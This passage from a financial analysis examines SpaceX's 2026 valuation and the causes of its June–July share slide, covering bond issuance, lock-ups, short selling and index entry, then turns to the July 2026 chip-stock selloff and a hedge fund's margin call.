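Tilson's multiple leaves out the cancellable contracts with Anthropic and Google, and Black's counts money that hadn't arrived, so neither is the one correct figure. Even on Black's more generous measure, SpaceX was extremely expensive. Black had asked Grok, SpaceX's own chatbot, whether any company worth over $1 trillion had ever traded above 40 times forward revenue. Grok answered no and gave Nvidia's usual range as 10 to 25 times. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence for a historical record, though the comparison with Nvidia matches Black's other figures.

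Some defenders objected to comparing SpaceX with other companies on present sales. Albergotti (2026), in *Why SpaceX defies valuations*, called this "a pretty silly exercise" because buyers were paying for businesses that didn't exist yet. That is a fair objection to anyone who treats a price of 92 times revenue as proof of a bubble, but it leaves buyers with very little to check the price against.

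### The argument that 2026 was nothing like 1999

Gavin Baker, a hedge fund investor, defended AI companies more broadly on the All-In podcast shortly before SpaceX listed. Richmond (2026), in *Hedge Fund Investor Says Today's AI Boom Is 'Nothing' Compared to 1999*, summarises his argument that investors in 1999 bid up companies with hardly any revenue, while the leaders of the AI boom, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, are "extraordinarily real businesses" with paying customers. Baker thought 2021 was a much closer parallel.

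Cathie Wood, who runs the technology investment firm ARK, gave another reason why this boom might last. At a May panel, transcribed in Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, she argued that the technologies of 1999 weren't ready and cost too much, whereas those of 2026 work and are quickly getting cheaper. ARK estimates that the cost of AI falls 54% each time cumulative production doubles. People find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper, and Wood expected the resulting productivity to lift economic growth to 6–8% a year.

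The optimists' best evidence was revenue growth. Investors had long worried that companies build too much of a new technology before customers start paying for it, as happened with railways and fibre-optic cable. The journalist Derek Thompson had taken the idea of an AI bubble seriously, but he grew less confident in it because AI revenue was surging alongside the spending. He cited the payments company Stripe, which said AI companies were increasing revenue faster than any earlier generation of companies it had seen.

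All of this is good evidence that AI isn't a fad, but Schiff doesn't claim it is. It is weaker evidence about share prices, since Cisco was also a real business when its shares peaked in 2000. Falling costs can also hurt sellers. If prices fall as fast as costs, revenue shrinks unless customers at least double their use each time the price halves.

On the same panel, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compared AI developers with mobile phone networks. Mobile data traffic grew by a factor of many thousands, but most of the networks' shares were no higher than in 2000. The author Sebastian Mallaby called AI "an A+ technology and a C- business model", although he thought chipmakers' high prices were justified and didn't see an overall bubble.

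SpaceX is also an awkward example of fast AI growth, because its AI segment's revenue was nearly flat at the start of 2026. Companies like Anthropic were growing fast, and SpaceX benefited mainly by renting them computing power.

Baker's preferred comparison wasn't very reassuring either. The S&P 500 fell about 25% between January and October 2022, so anyone who bought at the end of 2021 had a bad year even though the businesses were real. Baker also warned that a drop of 10–20% in the whole market could push volatile AI shares down 30–40%. His defence of AI companies' long-run value is compatible with most of what happened to SpaceX in July.

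### Price targets from $190 to $800

The banks that sold the IPO had to wait 25 days before publishing research on the shares, and most published on 7 July. Their price targets, analysts' estimates of where a share will trade, usually in 12 to 18 months, were almost all high. Tully (2026), in *SpaceX stock falls back to earth shortly after Wall Street analysts release*, counted 17 banks with targets. The lowest target was Stifel's $190, and the median was $225, almost exactly the June peak and 41% above the previous day's close.

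| Bank | Price target | Market value at that price |
|---|---|---|
| Stifel | $190 | $2.5tn |
| Goldman Sachs | $205 | $2.7tn |
| J.P. Morgan | $225 | $3.0tn |
| Bank of America | $235 | $3.1tn |
| Morgan Stanley | $300 | $3.9tn |
| Raymond James | $800 | $10.5tn |

Raymond James was looking ahead to 2031, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

The banks argued that SpaceX's dominance of rocket launches lets it put up satellites more cheaply than anyone else. Starlink and its mobile phone service then turn those satellites into steady income, which helps pay for AI. In Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026), Bank of America's analysts call this a "powerful flywheel". According to The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026), Morgan Stanley expected most of the AI money to come at first from renting out computing power, and later from selling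 complete AI services. The bank forecast revenue of $319 billion in 2030 and $3.3 trillion in 2040. Getting from $45 billion to $319 billion in four years takes growth of 63% a year.

The same analysts acknowledged that SpaceX would need large amounts of outside money. Morgan Stanley expected capital spending to reach $300 billion a year by 2031 and didn't expect the company to generate spare cash before 2035. Between 2027 and 2034, SpaceX would need about $84 billion a year from outside investors and lenders, or roughly $670 billion in total. Goldman Sachs thought it would have to borrow about $270 billion by 2030. The bullish forecasts therefore hold only if investors and lenders remain willing to fund SpaceX for most of a decade.

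Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, didn't think the price targets contained much information. Fourteen of the 17 fell between $200 and $250. Ritter told Tully that analysts seemed to take the current price, add a big percentage and stay close to one another. The bunching looks suspicious, given how much the banks disagreed. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley differed by years on when SpaceX would start producing spare cash, and J.P. Morgan treated rockets as central while Morgan Stanley treated them as a small part of the value.

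### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX gave the most optimistic figure in its prospectus, where it estimated its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia, and called it the largest in human history. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue all sellers would receive if every possible customer bought the product.

Rockets and other space services account for $370 billion of the market SpaceX claimed, and satellite connectivity accounts for $1.6 trillion. The remaining $26.5 trillion, or 93%, is AI, including $22.7 trillion for business software. In 2025, SpaceX's AI segment took in about one dollar for every $8,000 of the AI market the company claimed.

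MoffettNathanson called the estimate "absurd". SpaceX itself cautions in its prospectus against giving such estimates "undue weight" and says they may prove inaccurate. The estimate can't justify any particular share price, because it leaves out SpaceX's share of the market and its profit. If AI did become a market of that size, a 1% share would bring in $265 billion a year, but investors disagreed about whether SpaceX could win even that much.

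### Who had money at stake

The 23 underwriting banks had already earned fees from the IPO, and most of that money went to the five that handled roughly 85% of the shares. They could expect more, because SpaceX will raise much of the outside money it needs through the same banks. Goldman Sachs and Bank of America also helped arrange its loans. Axios remarked that it would take a "courageous analyst" to recommend selling. But some bullish research came from firms outside the deal. Before the listing, New Street published a best-case value of $330 a share, according to Traders Union's *SpaceX draws bullish Wall Street coverage ahead of Nasdaq debut*.

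Early shareholders had much more money at stake. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials* lists Founders Fund, DFJ, D1 Capital, Fidelity and Thrive Capital among them. Musk had by far the most at stake. He owned about 4.8 billion shares, excluding those he keeps only if SpaceX meets its extraordinary targets, so each $1 change in the share price changed the value of his holding by about $4.8 billion.

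The critics weren't all disinterested either. Kass had sold the shares short at $213, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. He was still betting on a further fall with the price near $123 (Kass, 2026, *SpaceX's Intrinsic Value Is Approximately $70 a Share*). Tilson publishes newsletters, and a bold call attracts readers. Burry said he had no position, and Eisman stressed that he wasn't advising anyone to bet against the shares, telling Tully that "a lot of things can be ridiculous for a long time."

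### The profit that the July price required

Suppose an investor bought SpaceX at a market value of $1.7 trillion and wanted a return of 10% a year for five years. SpaceX doesn't plan to pay dividends, so the whole return would have to come from a higher share price.

1. Growth of 10% a year for five years multiplies the value by 1.1⁵, or about 1.61. SpaceX would have to be worth $2.74 trillion in July 2031.
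2. If investors then pay 25 times earnings, SpaceX needs a yearly profit of $2.74 trillion ÷ 25, or about $110 billion.

The profit SpaceX would need depends heavily on the multiple. Tully gives 31 as the average for the "Magnificent Seven", a group of American technology companies that includes Nvidia and Alphabet. At 31 times earnings, SpaceX would need to earn about $88 billion. But buyers pay that much only for profits they expect to keep growing quickly, so this lower figure assumes that SpaceX would still have a lot of growth ahead of it in 2031.

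Ritter used $100 billion a year as the profit of a company in Nvidia's class. SpaceX would have to go from a $4.9 billion loss to that level of profit in five years. Under Morgan Stanley's revenue forecast for 2030, a $110 billion profit would require a 34% margin, which is high for a business that has to keep replacing its chips.

The calculation also understates the profit SpaceX would need, because it assumes the company issues no new shares. If SpaceX raised Morgan Stanley's $84 billion a year by selling shares from 2027 to 2030, the new shareholders would want their 10% too. The required market value would rise to about $3.17 trillion and the required profit, at 25 times earnings, to $127 billion. Borrowing the money instead would avoid the extra shares but add interest payments. SpaceX had also agreed to hand over 262 million shares as part of a purchase of radio spectrum from EchoStar,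 and it had an option to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion in shares.

The research firm New Constructs calculated that SpaceX's revenue would have to grow about 60-fold in a decade, or about 51% a year, to justify a $1.75 trillion valuation. Tully (2026) writes in *SpaceX needs to grow 60x in a decade* that no company has come close to this. Black put expected long-term growth at 35–40% a year, which would multiply revenue by 20 to 29 over ten years.

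An investor could think SpaceX will probably disappoint and still reasonably buy shares at a valuation of $1.7 trillion, because a share price is an average over good and bad outcomes. Suppose that Raymond James has a one-in-six chance of being right about $800 a share in 2031, and that otherwise SpaceX is worth Morningstar's $780 billion plus 10% a year. Ignoring new shares, the average is slightly more than the required $2.74 trillion.

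But a price built this way is very sensitive to opinion. Suppose the same investor lowers their estimate of the chance of the $800 outcome from one in six to one in twelve. The price worth paying in July 2026 then drops by more than a quarter, to about $1.26 trillion, or $96 a share, even if SpaceX's current earnings stay the same.

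## What pushed SpaceX shares down in June and July 2026

SpaceX published no results between its listing on 12 June and 4 August, so investors had no new accounts to react to when the shares fell by nearly half from their peak. Reporters and analysts suggested many other causes, a few affecting the whole AI industry but many specific to SpaceX. This matters for Schiff's argument because a fall caused by a shortage of shares in June and an expected glut in August would be weak evidence about Nvidia or Alphabet.

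### Two slides with a rebound between them

The shares fell in two stages. Investing.com's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)* (2026) shows a 23% drop in three trading days, from a close of $201.80 on 16 June to $154.60 on 22 June. The shares recovered to $170.86 by 30 June, then fell more slowly but further. By 20 July they had lost 30% of their 30 June price, and they ended the month at $108.37, according to Digrin's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)* (2026).

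| Date (2026) | News | SpaceX's move |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June | SpaceX agrees to buy Cursor | +4.8% |
| 17 June | No bad news about the company | −5.0% |
| 22 June | SpaceX announces its first bond sale | −16.4% |
| 23 June | The bond sale raises $25 billion | +1.0% |
| 2–9 July | SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100; banks publish bullish research | −6.1% |
| 16 July | SpaceX scrubs a Starship test flight | Little changed by the afternoon |

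In these prices, the highest close was $201.80, on 16 June. The $211.39 that Equibles gives as the top of its range doesn't match any close in June. The fall from the highest close to the close on 20 July was therefore about 41%, not 43%.

The shares moved by 4% or more on eight of their first 14 trading days. They rose 7.2% on 29 June and fell 7.8% two days later. Reporters can nearly always find something that happened that day to explain a 5% move in a share this volatile, so the published explanations are guesses, even if some are well informed.

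### How a small float exaggerates a rise

Investors traded 522 million shares on the first day, equal to 82% of the roughly 639 million SpaceX sold in its IPO. Over the first five trading days they traded 1.57 billion, so the average share in the float changed hands about two and a half times.

When a share price looks absurdly high, the first to sell are normally the people who have owned the shares longest and paid least for them. Lock-ups stopped those people from selling their SpaceX shares, and once eager buyers had bought what they wanted, little demand was left at those prices. Dominic Pappalardo, a strategist at Morningstar Wealth, gave roughly this account in ABC News' *Why has SpaceX stock continued to fall?* (2026), adding that interest faded as SpaceX dropped out of the headlines. The trading volume on 2 July, only 61 million shares, fits his account.

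The float was about the same size on 16 June as on 20 July, so it can explain why the price had so far to fall but not why it started falling. The shares peaked on 16 June and closed $24 lower that afternoon, so nearly a quarter of the 46% fall took place within hours, on a day when the shares finished higher than they had started.

### The Cursor purchase

SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares on the day its stock peaked, as Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. Issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders because each share then represents a smaller part of the company. At that day's closing price, $60 billion came to about 297 million new shares, or 2.3% of the full share count.

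Investors seemed to welcome the purchase of Cursor at first. Morningstar's *SpaceX rally continues, expanding sky-high valuations* (2026) noted that the shares rose 4.8%. That added about $122 billion to SpaceX's market value, twice the price of Cursor. The next day the shares lost slightly more than they had gained. Over the two days the price fell only from $192.50 to $191.82, which leaves hardly any fall for the purchase to explain.

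Even on the worst assumption, that Cursor was worth nothing, the dilution would justify a fall of only 2–3%. (By the time the deal closed on 14 August, SpaceX's accounts valued it at $42.5 billion, according to Equibles.)

### The bond sale and the worst day

The bond sale is a much more likely cause. SpaceX announced it on Monday 22 June, and the shares closed 16.4% lower, a loss of about $400 billion. This was the second-largest one-day loss of market value by any company on record, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in InvestmentNews' *SpaceX IPO rocket plunges $400B wiping $300B off Musk's fortune* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Falls for Third Day, Erases $600 Billion in Market Value* (2026) described the bonds as the start of an expected borrowing spree to pay for AI.

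Borrowing can lower a share price because lenders get paid before shareholders. Interest reduces profits, and a company that borrows soon after raising a large sum may be planning to spend more than investors had expected. Wealth Professional's *SpaceX loses nearly a quarter of its value in three trading days* cites Reuters for much the same point.

But the amount of new borrowing was small. SpaceX sold bonds due between 2031 and 2056, paying interest of 5.35% to 6.65%. According to SpaceX (2026), the money would first repay a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company takes while it arranges something longer. That left about $5 billion, before fees, for anything new. According to Euronews (2026), the loan dated from SpaceX's merger with xAI, so the debt was related to AI, but SpaceX already owed it. On 5 June, a week before the shares began trading, SpaceX's *Prospectus for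 the public offering to retail investors* (2026) had mentioned both the loan and the possibility of replacing it with bonds.

Interest on the new bonds comes to about $1.46 billion a year, a real cost for a loss-making company. But SpaceX had $100.8 billion in cash on 19 June, and shareholders lost sixteen times the value of the bond issue in a day, so the extra debt alone can't account for the loss. If the announcement caused the fall, it did so by changing how much investors expected SpaceX to spend later.

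Press reports on Monday had put the debt sale at $20 billion. On Tuesday SpaceX raised $25 billion, and its shares fell as low as $147.11 during the day but closed 1% higher. If investors were mainly worried about the amount of debt, the larger sale should have pushed the shares down again, so the higher close is some evidence against that explanation.

By late Thursday, the bonds had also lost around $305 million relative to US government bonds, according to Alliance News' *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* (2026), which called the speed of the decline rare. That is about 1.2% of the amount raised. Bondholders only need SpaceX to survive and pay its debts, so despite this modest loss, investors could still have much greater doubts about whether its AI plans would ever make shareholders much money.

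The fall on 22 June had other possible causes. Financial News' *SpaceX Plunges for Third Straight Day on Bond Issuance* (2026) cited a worldwide outage at X, and InvestmentNews mentioned rising interest-rate expectations and a downgrade of SpaceX's environmental and governance rating. There was also good news, as a startup called Reflection agreed to rent computing power in a deal that could bring in $6.3 billion, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Shares End First Week of Trading Up 37% From IPO Price* (2026) recorded an 8.3% fall over the two trading days before the announcement, so the bond sale probably sped up a decline that had already begun.

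### Joining the Nasdaq 100

In the week of 6 July, SpaceX joined the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. Funds that track the index have to own its members, so they had to buy SpaceX shares regardless of the price. One of the largest, Invesco's QQQ, held 39.7 million shares on 22 July, according to Morningstar's *Why SpaceX's earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock sales*. That is about 6% of the shares sold in the IPO.

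The Straits Times reported that by 15 July the shares had dropped some 13% since joining the index, even though index funds had to buy them. David Brown, a finance professor at the University of Arizona, told ABC News that everyone knew the funds would have to buy. Traders could buy beforehand and sell to the funds when the shares joined the index. This early buying may explain some of the rebound in late June, and once it ended, the shares had lost a source of demand that wouldn't soon return. Index entry therefore helps explain why the July slide began when it did, but does little to explain its size.

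### The lock-up schedule and its price trigger

Most companies release all their locked-up shares 180 days after an IPO. SpaceX instead spread the releases over a year, a plan that BNN Bloomberg's *SpaceX to allow early share resale before usual six-month lock-up* (2026) described in May. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk can't sell a single SpaceX share for a year*, counted 15 dates on which someone could start selling. The main ones, with the calendar dates that Webull took from the final prospectus, were these:

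| Date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| 6 August 2026, after second-quarter results | 20% of the staged pool, or 30% if the share price is high enough |
| 20 August, 9 and 24 September, 9 and 24 October | 7% each time |
| After third-quarter results | 28% |
| 8 December 2026 | What remains of employees' shares |
| February–August 2027 | Large institutional investors' shares |
| June 2027 | Musk's shares |

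The price condition applied to the extra 10% in August. According to Tokenomist, the shares had to trade at least 30% above the IPO price ($175.50 or more) on at least five of the ten trading days ending on the day of the results. Results were due on 4 August, so the ten days began on 22 July. The shares had closed above $175.50 on only four days, all in June. On 22 July they touched $115.26, so they would have had to rise 52% almost at once to meet the condition.

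The condition slowed the fall slightly, because a low price kept a third of the shares that could have been released in August off the market. But once the price was well below $175.50, further falls didn't hold back any more shares.

Even the smaller release was expected to be much larger than the 639 million shares investors had bought in the IPO. Morningstar expected nearly a billion shares. KeyBanc, an investment bank, expected about 11% of all SpaceX shares, or roughly 1.4 billion, according to The News International's *SpaceX stock under pressure as short sellers increase bets* (2026). Investors now had to guess what price would attract enough buyers. Many of the new sellers would have paid so little for their shares that they could profit at almost any price.

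Nicolas Owens, the Morningstar analyst who covers SpaceX, thought it "conceivable" that anticipation of these sales explained a good deal of the slump. One objection is that anyone who paid $225 in June could have read about the plan in May, and in a well-informed market the price would have reflected it from the first day.

The small float weakens that objection. Most investors who expected the August release and thought the shares too expensive didn't own any, so they could act on that view only by not buying or by selling short. Short positions take time to build, so the price could have adjusted gradually over June and July to information that was public in May.

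Few insiders could sell their shares yet when SpaceX fell in July, which some accounts of the fall overlooked. Justus Parmar of Fortuna Investments, which owns SpaceX shares, told The Straits Times on 15 July that a good number of holders wanted to cash in. The lock-up still prevented most early holders from selling on the stock exchange. SpaceX had set aside up to 5% of the IPO, or at most 32 million shares, for employees, business contacts and its executives' friends and families, and the lock-up didn't cover those purchases. The sellers in July must have been mainly people who had bought in the IPO or afterwards, along with short sellers.

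### How much the short sellers sold

S3 Partners, which tracks short selling, counted about 185 million SpaceX shares sold short in mid-July, worth $25 billion and equal to 29% of the float. By late July, Benzinga reported that S3's figure had passed $26 billion. The share price had fallen to about $115 by then, so $26 billion represented about 226 million shares, over a fifth more than in mid-July.

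A rival firm, Ortex, gave much higher figures. BNN Bloomberg's *Short sellers notch US$15.5 billion profit as SpaceX shares slide* (2026) cites Ortex's count of 360 million shares on loan by 21 July, or 56% of the float. An investor can borrow a share without having sold it yet, so S3's count is probably the better guide to selling. Ortex estimated the short sellers' paper profits at $15.5 billion, while S3 put them at more than $7 billion.

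Short selling lowers the price by adding to the supply. When someone borrows a share and sells it, both the lender and the buyer count it among their investments. SpaceX had 639 million shares in its float and 185 million sold short, so other investors had to be willing to hold 824 million. Short sellers had effectively enlarged the float by 29% before any lock-up ended.

That is a lot of extra supply, but it arrived slowly. The 185 million shares average about 8 million a day over the 22 trading days to 15 July, and at least 61 million shares changed hands on every trading day up to 2 July. Short sellers could have added steady pressure without being responsible for a day like 22 June. Many of them were also responding to the high price that Black and Tilson complained about, so blaming them for the fall partly repeats the complaint that the shares were overpriced.

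Short sellers weren't in a hurry to take their profits. Ortex's co-founder, Peter Hillerberg, said they were "leaning in harder" as the price fell. Musk warned on X on 17 July that firms with large short positions in SpaceX probably wouldn't survive. The threat has some basis, because short sellers must eventually buy back the shares they sold in July, whatever the price, and a sudden rise can force many to do so at once.

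### Interest rates, Starship and Chinese rockets

The Straits Times attributed the fall partly to fears that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates. Higher rates hurt companies whose profits, like SpaceX's, are far in the future.

The effect of interest rates is too small to explain much of the fall. Suppose that all of SpaceX's value came from profits ten years away, and that investors wanted a return of 10% a year. If they began to want 11%, the shares would be worth about 9% less. For interest rates alone to produce a fall of 46%, the required return would have to rise to about 17%. Nobody expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates by anything close to that much. If the profits were twenty years away, an extra percentage point would have a larger effect, but it would still lower the shares' value by only about 17%.

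The Starship delay came too late to explain most of the fall. SpaceX had scheduled the rocket's thirteenth test flight, its first since the listing, for Thursday 16 July, but called it off because of engine trouble. The shares had already fallen to about $133 by then. They lost about another $13 over the next two trading days, and the delay may well have contributed, since the orbital data centres depend on Starship. But scrubbed launches are routine in rocket testing and reveal less than a failed flight would.

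Competition from Chinese reusable rockets would also be a worry specific to SpaceX. If a Chinese company could land and refly its boosters cheaply, SpaceX would have to share the launch market or cut its prices. But launches brought in only 22% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and its own Starlink business is the larger customer for its rockets. A rival's progress over several years could justify a lower value for the company, but it poorly explains why the shares lost $71 between the peak on 16 June and the close on 22 June.

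### Testing the AI explanation by its timing

If news about AI brought SpaceX shares down, the news should have come before the fall. Schiff named the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 20 July. The table shows how much of the decline from the peak to $120 had happened by various dates.

| Date (2026) | Price | Below the $225.64 peak | Share of the fall to $120 completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | $201.80 | 11% | 23% |
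| 18 June | $185.00 | 18% | 38% |
| 22 June | $154.60 | 31% | 67% |
| 26 June | $153.23 | 32% | 69% |
| 30 June | $170.86 | 24% | 52% |
| 2 July | $162.00 | 28% | 60% |
| 9 July | $152.16 | 33% | 70% |
| 13 July | About $137 | 39% | 84% |
| 16 July | About $133 | 41% | 88% |
| 20 July | About $120 | 47% | 100% |

(From the highest close instead of the peak, the shares were down 24% on 26 June.)

Kimi K3 can't be the main reason for the 46% fall, because most of the fall came before the model's release. If it came out as early as the Independence Day weekend, 60% of the fall had already happened, and if it came out in the week before Schiff's post, at least 84% had. The model may have hurt the shares in the days around 20 July, when investors were also reacting to the Starship delay.

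This test is unfair to Schiff because it counts the first slide in full and ignores the rebound. On 30 June SpaceX traded at $170.86, with the bond sale already known and the wildest trading over. The shares then lost 30% in under three weeks. Two-thirds of that drop had happened by 13 July, so Kimi K3 probably explains only the end of it, but other worries about AI could have contributed all month. Chip shares also fell in July. The most popular explanation for SpaceX's decline, doubt about borrowing to build data centres, applied equally to other companies. If that doubt drove the shares down, the fall supports Schiff's warning even though the bonds were SpaceX's own.

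SpaceX shares fell 5.0% on 17 June. The Nasdaq 100 fell 0.5% that day, according to the index prices shown with *SpaceX's Market Cap Surge Makes the $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition Look Nearly Free* (Ehsan, 2026). Gavin Baker's warning about how far AI shares could drop implied that volatile ones are two or three times as sensitive as the market. Even at three times, the market's fall would account for a loss of only about 1.6%, which suggests that more than two-thirds of SpaceX's fall that day was specific to the company.

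To account for SpaceX's 16.4% fall on 22 June, the Nasdaq 100 would have had to drop about 5.5% that day. A drop that large would have made headlines as a market crash, but the day's headlines were about SpaceX. The first slide therefore looks overwhelmingly like a correction of SpaceX's own inflated price. By the same ratio, the Nasdaq 100 would have had to fall 10–15% between 30 June and 20 July to account for the second slide. If it fell less, index entry, short selling and the approaching lock-up release would have to explain the rest. The chip index is arguably a fairer comparison for July, because SpaceX has far more to do with AI data centres than the average Nasdaq company.

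Neither measure can show precisely how much each cause contributed to the fall. Five weeks of volatile trading are too few to measure how sensitive SpaceX normally is to the market, and Baker's ratio was only a rough guess about AI shares in general. The causes also reinforced one another. Bad news about AI lowers a share's price more when buyers expect a billion more shares to reach the market, and investors worry more about an approaching lock-up release when the news is bad. SpaceX's fall may also have hurt other AI shares, because investors can become nervous about all their AI holdings when a $2 trillion company loses a fifth of its value in a week.

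## Why chipmakers and other AI-linked shares fell in July 2026

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (the chip index) tracks 30 of the world's largest chipmakers. It set a record on 22 June 2026, the day SpaceX shares had their worst one-day fall, 16.4%. Investors were still bidding up AI hardware shares that day, so it is hard to blame SpaceX's first slide on a general retreat from AI. In July, however, the chip index fell 21%, its worst month since October 2008, according to Vlastelica (2026) in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*. SpaceX shares fell 37% that month.

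### A record quarter, then a 21% fall

The fall followed a gain of 87.8% in the index from April to June, the largest for any quarter in records going back to 1994, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026). Chip shares fell the day after the record, as BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported, but the sharper fall came at the start of July. Constantin (2026), in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*, recorded drops of 6.3% on 1 July and 5.4% on 2 July. The 12% in the headline is the rounded sum of the two, but the second drop applied to a smaller base, so the combined loss was 11.4%, the figure in Schwab Network's *Chip Stocks Kick Off July on a Sour Note* (2026).

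Combining the daily and monthly figures gives the approximate course of the fall:

| Close (2026) | Chip index against its 22 June record |
|---|---|
| 30 June | −3% |
| 2 July | −14% |
| 10 July | −11% |
| 17 July | −20% |
| 29 July | −29% |
| 31 July | −23% |

Chipmakers lost $2.2 trillion of market value in July. The index swung by at least 2% during each of the month's 22 trading days. It still ended July up nearly 60% for the year, having lost less than half of its second-quarter gain.

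### Which companies fell furthest

van Doorn (2026), in *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*, checked 523 shares, including the whole S&P 500, and listed those that had lost at least a quarter of their value by 17 July. The forward price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months.

| Company | Business | 1–17 July | 2026 to 17 July | Forward price-earnings ratio, end of 2025 | Same ratio, 17 July |
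|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell | Designs chips | −36.7% | +122% | 24.0 | 36.7 |
| Intel | Designs and manufactures chips | −31.9% | +158% | 61.2 | 66.5 |
| Micron | Makes memory chips | −26.5% | +197% | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| SanDisk | Makes flash memory | −40.4% | +471% | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI computing | −26.5% | +2% | – | – |
| Microsoft | Large investor in OpenAI | Fell less than 25%, if at all | – | – | – |

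Microsoft belongs to the S&P 500 and isn't on the list of the biggest losers, so it can't have fallen by 25%. The other rows come from that list, so they make July look worse than it was for AI companies in general. Nvidia and Broadcom, two of the largest chip designers, rose over the month.

The most dramatic case was SanDisk, whose shares rose 858% in the first half of the year and lost almost half their value in July. Yet they traded at only 6.4 times next year's expected profit. That ratio had halved since December because analysts' profit forecasts had risen about twelvefold, much faster than the share price. Investors buying at that ratio did not need to expect decades of growth. By comparison, Cisco traded at 222 times its past earnings in March 2000.

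Investors needed memory makers' profits to last, and those profits often don't. Memory prices soar when supply is short and collapse when new factories open. Micron's revenue fell 49% in its 2023 financial year. If SanDisk's profit fell by three-quarters, the same share price would be about 26 times earnings instead of 6.4. A share can therefore look cheap and still be in a bubble if the company's profits come from a temporary shortage.

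Marvell's profit forecasts grew by about 45% while its share price more than doubled, so a good part of the gain came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit.

### Doubts about technology companies' spending

Chipmakers depend on the cloud companies' capital spending. In the second quarter, even Alphabet's capital spending of $44.9 billion exceeded the $39.1 billion its operations brought in, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026).

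The biggest customers weren't cutting back, however. Bank of America expected worldwide spending on cloud and AI infrastructure to approach $1.5 trillion by 2027, up 40–50% in a year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. chip stocks hit rocky patch* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft reaffirmed their spending plans in the last week of July. Investors worried about what would come afterwards. If customers raise their spending by 50% one year and then hold it steady, chipmakers' growth drops from 50% to zero, and shares priced for more growth can fall a long way even though orders stay at a record level.

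Some chipmakers' shares fell even after good results. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and many others, beat forecasts on 16 July and raised its spending plans. Its shares lost 7% in Taipei the next day, according to Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks*. On 29 July the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix announced a sixfold rise in quarterly profit, and its shares fell 19%.

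Investors may have expected even more, or feared that such profits would attract new supply. ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory maker, had just listed its shares, and Axios saw the listing as a sign that memory might be less scarce than investors had thought. Investors could believe this without doubting AI, because memory can get cheaper while companies keep building data centres. Axios also named Kimi K3, the Chinese model Schiff had pointed to.

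Interest rates are a weak explanation for the first fall. Chip shares lost 11.4% in two days even though a poor jobs report had just made a rate rise look less likely. Rates may have mattered more later in the month. By 17 July, futures prices implied a 52% chance of a rise in September, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026).

### Profit-taking and the shift into other shares

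Analysts who spoke to ABC News attributed the fall mainly to profit-taking. Anyone who had bought SanDisk shares at the start of the year had more than nine times their money by the end of June. But investors had large gains in May too, so profit-taking doesn't explain why so many of them sold in July.

That explanation implies that the shares that had risen most should have fallen most. SanDisk fits this pattern, and so does Nvidia, which was up only 10% for the year in mid-July. CoreWeave doesn't fit, because it had gained about 39% in the first half and then fell exactly as far as Micron, whose shares had quadrupled. CoreWeave needs a lot of capital to buy the chips it rents out, so doubts about AI spending better explain its fall.

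Many of the sellers bought other shares. Benzinga's *Chip Stocks' Worst Month Ever Versus Software* (2026) compares a fund of chip shares with a fund of software shares. Over the 14 months to mid-June, the chip fund beat the software fund by roughly 300%, because investors thought AI needed chips and would replace a lot of software. In July that trade reversed faster than ever.

The software rebound is hard to interpret. Investors may have come to expect less of AI and so seen it as less of a threat to software companies, or they may have decided that companies selling AI products would do better than those supplying the hardware. The second explanation is close to Schiff's view that a technology can succeed while its early favourites lose money.

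The Dow Jones Industrial Average closed at a record 52,900 on 2 July, the second day of the chip rout. This is limited evidence of a healthy market, because the Dow covers only 30 companies and one of them, Apple, rose 5% that day on a report about foldable iPhones. Neil Wilson, a strategist at Saxo, gave better evidence two weeks later when he told Morningstar that investors were moving from technology into energy, consumer staples and property. Schiff had warned on 13 July that a slowing AI boom would help drag down the whole stock market, but that hadn't happened by the end of the month, and the broader American market was still near its record on 29 July.

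### How a hedge fund had to sell

Some of the selling happened for reasons unrelated to investors' views on AI. Situational Awareness is a hedge fund founded in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had written a widely read essay predicting very fast AI progress. It started with about $225 million, gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and reached as much as $45 billion by early July, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*. The fund bet on AI infrastructure companies and against software companies such as Adobe, so it lost money on both bets when the market shifted in July.

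Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, describes how the losses fed on themselves, drawing largely on the Wall Street Journal:

1. The fund borrowed heavily to buy more shares than its own money could pay for.
2. The shares fell. Micron and SanDisk made up about a quarter of the fund's net assets, 李 and 杨 (2026), in *从“AI股神”抄底的“带血筹码”，Citadel已卖掉80%！*, reported, and they lost 29% and 47% in July.
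3. The banks that had lent the money demanded more collateral, which is known as a margin call.
4. The fund sold shares to raise cash. Its sales pushed prices down further, which reduced the value of what it still held and brought more margin calls.
5. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, betting that it would have to keep selling.
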